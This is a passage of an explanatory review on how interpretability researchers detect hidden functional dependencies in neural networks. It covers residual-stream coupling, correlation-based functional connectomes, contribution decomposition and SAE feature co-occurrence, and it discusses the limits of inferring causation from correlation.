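# Detecting hidden functional dependencies in neural networks from statistical co-variation

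## What is a hidden functional dependency, and why does the architecture not show it?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Before training, engineers choose the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each, and which units can feed which. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network makes few errors on its training data. Nobody specifies in advance what each part of the network will do or which parts will rely on each other.

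Two parts of a network are functionally coupled when changing one changes what the other does, or how much the other matters to the output. Two inputs are coupled when the network relies on the same weights to handle both. A hidden functional dependency is a coupling that the wiring diagram does not show. Searching for these dependencies is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people study these mechanisms because they specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and they hope that looking inside will help them predict and control its behaviour. Most methods for finding hidden dependencies start by measuring which quantities vary together, because a network has far too many pairs of parts to test each one.

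### What the wiring diagram contains

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in terms that later work has widely adopted. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately. A final matrix converts each vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

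Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. A layer "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by one of its weight matrices, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its update.

Since the updates add up, any component's output can influence any downstream component, not only the next one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) counted about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small in which one component can write something that another can read, though the model has only 12 layers and 144 attention heads. A diagram with an arrow for every pair would be correct but nearly useless for finding which parts work together. Many of the pairs may exchange no information, because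 a single head often uses only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far coupling can change while the diagram stays the same. Let $h$ be the residual stream and $g_i(h)$ the update that layer $i$ writes when it receives $h$. For a later layer $j$, they define

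$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

The first term is layer $j$'s update after layer $i$ has acted, and the second is its update with layer $i$ skipped. If the difference is zero, layer $j$ follows layer $i$ but does not depend on it. For larger groups, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller subsets explain, which leaves the part that depends on the whole group. They then divide the size of that part by the size of the last layer's actual update.

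In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with public training checkpoints, this ratio rose from 0.35 at the random starting weights to 0.62 at the last checkpoint tested, for pairs of adjacent layers. For groups of six adjacent layers, it rose from 0.02 to 0.98. The ratio is not a share of the update and can exceed 1. The coupling therefore changed during training while the architecture stayed the same. Kim and Lim also found that subtracting the joint part from the stream during a forward pass hurt the model's text prediction more than subtracting a random vector of the same length, in all 35 combinations of model and group size. They tested only adjacent layers, so whether layers separated by a gap are coupled remains open.

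Two components can also be coupled when the diagram shows no path between them. The heads of one attention layer run in parallel, so none of them receives another's output. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) nonetheless reports a strong coupling between two heads of the same layer, in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Removing each head on its own lowered the network's mean logit difference (the margin between its raw scores for competing answers) by amounts that sum to 2.244. Removing both at once lowered it by 0.732. The paper interprets the gap as redundancy. That may be too simple, because at least one of the single drops must have been 1.122 or more, so removing that head alone did more damage than removing both. This would be odd if the heads were just backups for each other. Either way,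 the importance of one head depends on whether the other is present.

### Why reading the weights does not settle it

The trained weights hold more information than the diagram. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix through which one layer writes by the matrix through which a later layer reads, and the product, a "virtual weight", describes how much of the first layer's output the second can pick up. Wang turns this into a score between 0 and 1,

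$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $W$ is the writing matrix, $R$ the reading matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Neuron pairs in GPT-2 small with a score of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, against 0.03 for random pairs, so the weights do carry a real signal. Wang is careful to describe the result as potential connectivity, a map of the channels that the weights permit, whatever traffic a given text sends through them.

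*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer transformer, shows that a large weight can be misleading. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the model's outputs raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is a side effect of fitting many connections through a narrow residual stream. Such weights are common. Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output increased the model's loss, its numerical measure of error, by only 0.01 nats. To find out which connections matter, one has to observe the network as it runs.

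### Neurons, heads, features and ablation

A neuron in a transformer is a single unit of an MLP layer. It projects the residual stream onto one direction and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a second direction to the stream, scaled by that activation. The activation is one number per token, so it is easy to correlate with the activations of other neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

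For each token, an attention head computes how strongly to draw on the tokens before it and copies information from them accordingly. Its output is a vector, so a single ordinary correlation coefficient is not enough to compare two heads.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It learns to rebuild those activations from a small number of active elements, and each element's direction is called an SAE feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, whereas a neuron stands for several. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and date its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A claim that two SAE features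 are coupled therefore assumes that the autoencoder identified those variables correctly.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The crude version sets the contribution to zero. Wang instead fixed a quantity inside each head at its average over a body of text. This removes what the head contributes about the particular input, but keeps the stream closer to its usual range than zeroing does.

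### Measuring statistical dependence

Two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are statistically dependent when knowing one helps to predict the other. In symbols, $P(X \mid Y) \neq P(X)$: the probabilities for $X$ shift once $Y$ is known. Faber, Antoneli and colleagues (2019), in *Critical elements for connectivity analysis of brain networks*, use this as the general notion and treat correlation as a special case of it. Three measures recur in the literature. Covariance averages the product of the two quantities' deviations from their means:

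$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E\big[(X - E[X])(Y - E[Y])\big].$$

Its size depends on the units. Pearson correlation removes the units by dividing by the two standard deviations, which confines the result to the range from −1 to 1:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X \, \sigma_Y}.$$

Both capture only straight-line relations. Mutual information responds to dependence of any shape:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

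For example, neuron A might have activations 0, 0, 2 and 2 on four equally likely inputs, while neuron B has 1, 3, 3 and 5. The means are 1 and 3. The products of the deviations are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the covariance is 1. The variances are 1 and 2, so the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The mutual information is half a bit, because B's value determines A's on half of the inputs (when B is 1 or 5), and on the other half (when B is 3) A is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Multiplying all of B's activations by ten would multiply the covariance by ten but would not change the correlation or the mutual information.

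These numbers fit two different networks. In one, B adds A's activation to a signal from elsewhere that runs 1, 3, 1, 3. In the other, B receives nothing from A, but both respond to the same words in the input. All three measures have the same values in both networks. Ablating A by setting it to zero changes B to 1, 3, 1, 3 in the first network and leaves B at 1, 3, 3, 5 in the second.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

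Neuroscientists have dealt with this ambiguity for decades and distinguish three kinds of connectivity. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. In a brain, this is the synapses and nerve fibres; in a transformer, it is the paths through the residual stream and the weights along them. Functional connectivity is any statistical dependence between the activities of two units, whether or not either influences the other. Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one unit on another under a stated causal model.

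Razi and Friston (2016) note in *The connected brain* that functional connectivity can be derived from effective connectivity but not the other way round. Schiefer, Niederbühl and colleagues (2017) explain in *From Correlation to Causation* that this is because networks with different wiring can produce exactly the same correlations, and because a correlation has no direction while an influence does. Two units can also correlate through a shared source of input, without any link between them. Functional coupling is closest to effective connectivity but somewhat broader. It includes the relation between the two heads in the jet classifier, which don't act on each other and whose relation appears only in their combined effect on the output.

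The term "functional connectivity" is confusing because it refers to statistical co-variation but sounds like a claim about function and connections. Work on language models has adopted it. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the functional connectivity of two neurons as the Pearson correlation of their activations over a sequence of tokens. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) builds "functional graphs" of attention heads from the similarity of their activations, and *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) starts from brain studies in which functional connectivity changes with the task. Other papers use "functional coupling" to mean only a correlation. The definitions are usually explicit, but a reader who skips them will infer more than the measurement supports.

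Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, criticize neuroscientists for describing correlations in causal terms. By their definition, one variable influences another if perturbing the first would change the second. Nearly every popular term in the field ("connectivity", "information flow", "Granger causality") suggests such an influence, but the methods compute functions of correlations. They argue that the wording matters because researchers who have measured correlations go on to write about controlling a network by stimulation or curing a disease by interfering with it, both of which depend on causal influence. Their examples include a sentence from a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote. They extend the criticism to effective connectivity, because its conclusions hold only within the class of models under comparison.

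They suggest plain terms such as "correlation", "conditional correlation" and "improvement in predictive power" instead. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) happens to follow this advice, since its title names what the experiment measured. It reports that a linear formula can predict a head's activations from those of three other heads, with a mean R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.71 for keys, one type of activation.

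### What has to vary

The average $E$ in the covariance formula is taken over whatever the researcher varies. Researchers have three main choices of what to vary, and they use each to answer a different question.

The most common way to measure co-variation is to vary the inputs. The researcher keeps the weights fixed, runs many texts through the model and records the activations. This shows which parts are active together on that kind of text, but the results may differ for another body of text.

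Researchers can instead keep the inputs fixed and vary the weights. They make small changes to the weights that keep the overall loss low, and record the loss on each input. If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, the network probably relies on the same weights for both. The loss kernel is the table of covariances between the losses on each pair of inputs. Wang's map is computed from a single fixed set of weights.

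A third approach is to shift the data distribution, for example by adding slightly more computer code, and record how a quantity measured on each component responds. The first-order response is called a susceptibility, and comparing susceptibilities shows which components respond similarly to changes in the data. The three approaches can disagree, since two neurons may both be active on every page of French and still perform unrelated functions there.

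### An advantage over brain research

Mehler and Kording are pessimistic about brains mainly because a recording of a few hundred neurons leaves out nearly all the cells that feed them, and the missing cells can produce almost any pattern of correlation among the recorded ones. Artificial networks do not have this limitation, because a researcher can read every activation. The researcher can also run the same input again with one component altered and compare the two runs number by number. Mehler and Kording say that many of the algorithms they criticise are meaningful for exhaustively recorded systems, and they mention engineered systems as a place to try them. They add that inferring causes at scale would still be extremely difficult.

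In Wang's study, the weight map of GPT-2 small grouped 30 heads into one community, which included all five of the model's known induction heads, the heads that let it copy a sequence from earlier in the same text. Ablating the whole community destroyed 94.7% of this copying ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads of the same size and layers. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. The other 25 had almost no effect individually, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time would have dismissed them.

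## What do correlations between neurons reveal?

Neuroscientists call a map of the functional connectivity between brain regions a functional connectome. The equivalent map for an artificial network contains the correlation between every pair of neurons across many inputs. Researchers have used these correlations to compare networks trained in different ways and to identify groups of neurons that a language model needs. The correlations are much weaker evidence of how a network arrives at its output, because a neuron's activation does not show what later layers do with it.

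### How to build a functional connectome

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Network*, set out the procedure for fully connected networks, in which every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. They run $N$ inputs through a trained network and record the activation of each hidden neuron, meaning each neuron between the input and the output layer. This gives a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. They compute the Pearson correlation $\rho_{jk}$ between every two columns, take its absolute value, and set the diagonal to zero because a neuron always correlates perfectly with itself:

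$$G_{jk} = \begin{cases} |\rho_{jk}| & \text{if } j \neq k,\\ 0 & \text{if } j = k. \end{cases}$$

The matrix $G$ includes pairs of neurons that no weight connects directly, such as neurons in the same layer or several layers apart. Zhang and colleagues chose Pearson correlation mainly for practical reasons. Partial correlation, which removes the influence of the other neurons, is hard to estimate when there are many neurons, and estimates of mutual information are often inaccurate. The procedure works for any unit that has one number per input, including SAE features.

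$G$ has an edge between every pair of neurons, which makes its structure hard to see, so Zhang and colleagues keep only some edges. They start with the maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that joins all the neurons without forming a loop and has the largest total weight. Then they add the strongest remaining edges until the graph reaches a chosen density, the share of possible edges it contains. After that, they treat all the edges they kept as equal. A network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons has 79,800 pairs, so at a density of 2.5% the graph keeps 1,995 edges, 399 of which belong to the tree.

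Convolutional networks, which process images, need an extra step. Their usual unit is the channel, a filter that the network applies at every position of the image, so that each input produces a whole map of activations. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, reduce each map to one number before they correlate the channels. For a map $z$ of height $H$ and width $W$, they list three options:

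$$\max_{u,v} z[u,v], \qquad \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} z[u,v], \qquad \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} z[u,v]^2.$$

In a language model, the $N$ inputs can be the tokens of a single text, which gives every text its own connectome. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* trains a probe on these matrices. The probe is a small separate model that uses only the correlations to predict how well the language model will do on the text. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take an image and a text together, and warns that the graph is not a literal wiring diagram.

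### Small worlds and regularization

Zhang and colleagues first asked whether these graphs are small worlds, as functional brain networks seem to be. A small-world graph has many tight clusters, yet only a few steps separate any two nodes. They measured this with the coefficient

$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{\text{random}}}{L / L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $C$ is the average clustering coefficient (how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other), $L$ is the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, and the subscript marks the values for an equivalent random graph. A value above 1 counts as a small world. They trained ten networks for each of four architectures on each of three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). At a density of 2.5%, $\sigma$ lay between 3.0 and 5.0 for MNIST and CIFAR-10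 and between 1.6 and 2.6 for Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that the networks have a brain-like organization which makes information transmission efficient.

This conclusion does not follow from the measurement. An edge in the graph stands for a correlation, and many edges join neurons in the same layer, which pass no signals to each other, so a short path through such edges is not a route that information takes. The clustering is also partly a mathematical property of correlations. If neuron A correlates with B at 0.9, and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, so strong correlations tend to form triangles in any system. A random graph has no such constraint, so a network with random weights would be a more demanding baseline.

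Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more informative. They tested two regularization techniques, which stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step (half of them in this study), and batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread. They trained 20 networks with each technique and 20 with neither, and built graphs at densities from 2.5% to 20%. At the same density, the dropout networks had more clustering and longer paths than the plain ones, while the batch-normalization networks had less clustering and shorter paths.

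They suggest that dropout produces groups of neurons that encode similar features, and that this redundancy makes the network more robust. That is plausible, since a network that may lose any neuron at any step benefits from having copies. But their evidence consists of correlations, earlier studies of robustness, and an interpretation of clustering as fault tolerance taken from brain research. Testing the explanation would have required removing neurons from a cluster and checking whether the others compensated.

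### Keeping all the weights

Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, object to using a fixed threshold because changing it can considerably alter the graph and perhaps the study's result. They keep every correlation and track how the graph changes as the threshold rises from zero. Suppose the pairwise correlations among three neurons are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the neurons form a triangle. The weakest edge disappears at 0.5, which breaks the loop. One neuron splits off at 0.6, and the last two separate at 0.9. The method records the value at which the loop ends and the values at which the two new pieces appear.

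In general, new pieces appear at the weights in the maximum spanning tree, and loops end at all the other weights. To compare two networks, Songdechakraiwut and Wu sort each list of values, match the values in order and add up the squared differences. The method takes about a second for graphs with thousands of neurons and millions of edges. In their tests, other techniques from persistent homology, the same branch of mathematics, could handle only a few hundred neurons.

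They used hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons for MNIST and of 256 and 128 for Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional network, but built the connectome only from its two fully connected hidden layers, which also had 256 and 128 neurons. They computed the correlations on data set aside for this purpose. For each dataset they trained 20 networks with batch normalization, 20 with dropout, 20 with an $L^2$ penalty (which discourages large weights) and 20 with no regularization. An algorithm then sorted the 80 connectomes into four clusters without access to the training method. The purity of the clusters, meaning the share of networks that belong to the most common type in their cluster, was 0.78 for MNIST, 0.87 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.88 for CIFAR-10. Comparing the matrices entry by entry gave purities of only 0.32, 0.34 and 0.51.

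The entry-by-entry comparison probably fails because networks that start from different random weights do not put the same function in the same place, so neuron 17 in one does not correspond to neuron 17 in another. Songdechakraiwut and Wu avoid this problem by ignoring which neuron is which, so their summary cannot show which neurons depend on each other. The summary may also depend less on topology than it seems to. With 192 neurons there are 18,336 correlations, and all but 191 of them are in the list of loops. Comparing the sorted lists is therefore almost the same as comparing two histograms of correlation strength, and the six rival methods in the study do not include a histogram. Dropout may simply shift the overall level of correlation.

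In a second experiment, they computed ten connectomes for each network, one for each class of image, and tried to recover the classes by clustering. Purity was between 0.46 and 0.57. Random sorting into ten equal clusters of 20 would score about 0.2, not the 0.1 they give for chance, because purity counts whichever class is most common in each cluster. The result is still well above that, so the correlations in a connectome depend on the inputs as well as the network.

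The connectome also changes as the network learns. Wu and colleagues recomputed it after every pass through the training data. With little noise in the training images, the change between passes levelled off at about the same time as test accuracy. With very heavy noise, the connectome never settled and accuracy stayed low. In *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks*, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025) used these changes to adjust the learning rate. Their results depended on how many images they used to compute the correlations and how many layers they included.

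### What the construction discards

Taking the absolute value of correlations makes positive and negative relations look the same. Suppose two neurons respond to pictures of cats and a third responds to everything else. The first two duplicate each other, and the third is silent whenever they are active, yet all three pairs can have a correlation of 1 in the connectome. Songdechakraiwut and Wu acknowledge that there is no accepted standard on whether to do this, and keep only the size because they are interested in the strength of the relation. The choice is defensible because a later layer can subtract a signal as easily as add it, but someone looking for backup neurons would need to check the sign first.

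A threshold removes weak correlations and treats all those above the cut-off as equal. A fixed density adds another distortion because it gives every network the same number of edges, so the weakest edge may represent a correlation of 0.6 in one network and 0.2 in another. The spanning tree can add even weaker edges because it has to connect every neuron. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the density, and their ranking of dropout, plain and batch-normalization networks stayed the same across the range.

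Reducing a map to one number discards the positions of its responses. If two channels respond to opposite corners of the same picture and always have the same average, they correlate perfectly, even though no later filter with a narrow field of view receives both signals together. The three reductions can also give different results. A channel with one strong response and a channel with a faint response everywhere can have the same mean but very different maxima.

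### Functional networks in language models

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons instead of pairs, then removed the groups to see the effect. They studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. They define a neuron as one coordinate of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons.

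They extracted the groups with independent component analysis (ICA), a standard tool for brain scans. ICA assumes that the recorded signals $X$ are mixtures of a few hidden source signals $S$ that are statistically independent of each other,

$$X = AS,$$

and estimates both $S$ and the mixing matrix $A$. The entries of $A$ give the strength with which each source appears in each neuron. Liu and colleagues discard the small entries, and the neurons that remain for one source form a functional network.

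To test whether the same networks recur, Liu and colleagues took 100 samples each of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, and derived ten template networks for each kind of text. They then analysed another 100 samples one at a time and counted how many of the resulting networks had an overlap above 0.2 with a template. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The threshold is lenient, since two sets of 30 neurons reach it by sharing only ten. GPT-2 had many matches, up to 208 for a single template, while ChatGLM had 19 across all templates and all four kinds of text. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models divide their functions more finely and that short texts do not provide enough data to separate them. They may be right, but their results do not show stable networks in ChatGLM, the largest model.

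The masking experiment is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on several tasks and then switched off the neurons of ten functional networks, less than 2% of the total. Accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell from 86% to 56%. Accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive or negative fell from 92% to 54%, little better than guessing. Switching off a random 15% of the neurons, at least seven times as many, left the two scores at 85% and 91%.

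The networks varied widely in importance. In the news task, removing one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57%, almost as low as removing all ten networks did. Removing another network, with 72 neurons, lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Six of the ten networks each lowered it by less than three points when removed. So a group of neurons varying together does not establish that the model needs the group.

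The random comparison also fails to control for the size of neurons' outputs. The entries of $A$ are in the units of the original signals, so a neuron with a large output tends to have large entries and be selected. ICA may therefore have selected the neurons with the largest outputs, whose removal would do damage whether or not they formed a group. A comparison with random neurons whose outputs are equally large would separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues report no random comparison for Qwen and ChatGLM. Masking brought most scores on these models to or near zero because the models could no longer produce coherent answers, which suggests general damage more than the loss of a particular function.

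They also did the reverse and kept only the neurons in functional networks. For GPT-2 on the news task, 1,606 neurons were enough to match the full model's accuracy. They estimated that roughly 10% of neurons were necessary across the three models. These results apply only to the MLP layers, because they left the attention layers intact.

### From activations to contributions

A neuron can correlate with many others, and with the content of the input, without affecting the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) explains this with two terms from vision research. A neuron's receptive field is what activates it, and its projective field is the effect of its activity downstream. Activations reflect only the receptive field. Suppose three hidden neurons always have equal activations $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$,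 and the output is $y = 2h_1 - h_2$. All three pairwise correlations are 1, but when each activation is 3, the first neuron adds 6 to the output, the second subtracts 3, and the third has no effect.

Their method, CODEC, analyses these contributions in place of the activations. For networks that are not linear, they mostly calculate the contributions with a technique called Integrated Gradients. One version for a hidden layer is

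$$C_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha,$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations on the given image and $h'$ a baseline, for example zero. The formula moves the layer gradually from the baseline to its actual state and averages how sensitive the output is to neuron $j$ along the way. The contributions of all the neurons add up to the change in the output. For the same reason, Melander and colleagues can add up the contributions at all positions of a channel and get that channel's net effect, which makes the reduction to one number easier to justify than it is for activations. Positive and negative effects can still cancel in the sum.

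They applied this to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that assigns photographs to 1,000 classes, and set $y$ to the score of the network's top-ranked class. For 50,000 images, this gives a table of contributions for each layer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the table. Each element of the autoencoder, which they call a mode, is a set of channels that tend to contribute together. On average, the modes accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions.

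At every layer, fewer channels contributed substantially to a given decision than were substantially active. To test the modes, Melander and colleagues found the ones that correlated best with a class and removed their most prominent channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize black widows and little else. They repeated the test for all 1,000 classes, using both the contribution modes and modes from an autoencoder they had trained on activations. With the contribution modes, they had to remove fewer channels to destroy recognition of a class.

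The results for ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images, are the most direct evidence of how useful correlations are. In its residual stream and attention layers, the activation modes correlated better with the image classes than the contribution modes did, but removing them was less effective. Choosing which modes to remove by correlation would therefore have favored the less effective ones. In the deeper half of the residual stream, removing the activation modes also harmed other classes more than the intended one. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels carry information about a class while working against it, as inhibitory neurons do in the brain. Each measurement used ten classes with ten images each and was repeated six times per layer, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

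They also applied CODEC to a small network that predicts the responses of cells in the retina. The visual pattern that drove a cell depended on which combination of modes was active, so a fixed description of each cell would miss these changes.

CODEC improves on correlating activations, but the contribution it assigns to a neuron can differ from the effect of removing that neuron. If the output is the larger of two activations, 3 and 2.9, the formula assigns a contribution of 3 to the first neuron and 0 to the second. Yet removing the first would lower the output by only 0.1, to 2.9. The modes also leave out negative contributions, so they miss the channels that suppress an answer. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far only measured how long the contributions take to compute.

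A mode also does not show that the importance of one channel depends on another, since its channels may contribute together only because the same images drive them all. To test for such a dependence, a researcher would have to remove the channels individually and together, as with the two heads of the jet classifier.

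## Do language model features that fire together work together?

Because many neurons are polysemantic, researchers have begun to build the same kind of graph from SAE features. Amplifying a group of features that fire together can change a language model's answer predictably. But features also fire together when they only respond to the same word, and the autoencoder can create or hide such patterns.

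### Measuring how often two features fire together

An SAE feature has an activation of zero on most tokens, so researchers often record only whether it fires. They have to choose a threshold for "fires" and a window for "together", which can be a single token, a block of text or a whole document. For two features A and B, let $n_{11}$ be the number of windows in which both fire, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers in which only A or only B fires, and $n_{00}$ the number in which neither does. The phi coefficient is

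$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

This is the Pearson correlation of two quantities that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that A fires in 100 of 1,000 documents, B fires in 100, and both fire in 50. Then A fires alone in 50 documents, B fires alone in 50, and neither fires in 850, so

$$\phi = \frac{50 \times 850 - 50 \times 50}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 100 \times 900}} = \frac{40{,}000}{90{,}000} \approx 0.44.$$

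If the two features were independent, they would share about 10 documents, and phi would be 0. Four other common measures give different values for the same two cases:

| Measure | Formula | 50 shared documents | 10 shared documents (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | as above | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | $n_{11}/(n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01})$ | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Dice coefficient | $2n_{11}/(2n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01})$ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
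| Overlap coefficient | $n_{11}/\min(n_{11}+n_{10},\, n_{11}+n_{01})$ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Simple matching | $(n_{11}+n_{00})/1{,}000$ | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Simple matching is high in both cases because it counts as agreement every time neither feature fires, and sparse features rarely fire. A sixth measure, pointwise mutual information, compares the rate at which the features fire together with the rate expected by chance. Here it is $\log_2(0.05/0.01)$, or about 2.3 bits.

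Phi can understate a close relation when one feature is much more common than the other. If B fires in only 10 documents and A fires in those 10 and 90 others, B never fires without A, yet phi is only 0.30. The overlap coefficient is 1. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families of features in which specific features fire with a general one but rarely with each other. Phi can also overstate the relation between rare features. Two features that each fire once, in the same document, have a phi of 1 based on a single co-occurrence.

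### Features that co-occur have similar directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that fire together also lie near each other in activation space. They studied about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, through the model and took up to four 256-token blocks from each. A feature counted as firing if its activation exceeded 1, and two features co-occurred if both fired anywhere in the same block. A clustering algorithm then sorted the features into groups, or "lobes", using only these co-occurrences. They repeated the procedure with all five measures in the table.

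When the number of lobes was set to two, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Their null hypothesis was that co-occurring features are spread evenly through activation space, so that a feature's lobe is unrelated to its direction. To test this, they first clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, and calculated the mutual information between the two groupings, adjusted for chance agreement. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on held-out features. Phi gave the best match in both tests, with agreement between the groupings 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels and classifier accuracy 74 standard deviations above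 the level for random directions.

These figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the agreement is. With 16,000 features, shuffled labels almost always give an agreement close to zero, so even a modest real agreement is many standard deviations from the shuffled average. Comparing the result with an SAE trained on a network with random weights would be a harder test, as it would be for the small-world graphs of neurons.

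The lobes also provide no evidence that features influence one another. All the features come from one layer, and the SAE computes each separately from the same vector, so none can act on another there. Later layers might combine the features in a lobe, but the clustering does not test this. The simplest explanation of the lobes is that their features have a common cause, the kind of document. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the geometric structure forms.

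Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often features fire on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and compared this with the rate expected if the features were independent. Most features were independent, and a small fraction formed clusters. The clusters became smaller and fewer as the sparse autoencoder became wider, so they depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. In Gemma, strong co-occurrence at first came from the special token that opens every text, so Clarke and colleagues had to exclude that token.

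Some of their clusters are easier to understand as a whole. A feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" fire together on phrases from "many of" to "almost all of", and their relative strengths vary with the quantity described. In another cluster, features for different meanings of "how" fire together when the meaning is ambiguous. These features represent competing interpretations, but a co-occurrence graph connects them with the same kind of edge as features that combine into one meaning.

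Which features fire together also depends on the surrounding words. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun, such as "shovel", with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". In small artificial systems, sufficiently wide SAEs kept the noun's features and added some for the adjective, but in language models, adding an adjective also switched off some of the noun's features. A co-occurrence score averaged over thousands of documents hides such changes.

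Two other studies suggest how much of this structure may simply reflect the data. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) draws a graph for each of 2,048 features in GPT-2 small, connecting the tokens that occur together near the feature's strong activations. It then clusters the features by graph similarity and compares the clusters with rough labels, such as "mostly letters" or "mostly punctuation". The graph clusters had a purity of 0.760, close to the 0.754 for clustering by direction. Simply counting tokens did better, at 0.854, although the test favours this method because the labels come from the same tokens.

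*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found 141 groups of co-firing features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. The groups matched known biological functions, but the features contained little information about which genes regulate which others.

### Groups of features that change a model's answers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, went beyond clustering and intervened on the groups they found. They used Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of 16,384 features for the residual stream at each layer. A typical prompt stated the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ended with "The capital city of China is". For each layer, they selected every feature that was among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt. They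 then drew an edge from feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ to feature $j$ in the next layer if

$$\rho\big(a_i^{(\ell)},\, a_j^{(\ell+1)}\big) > 0.9,$$

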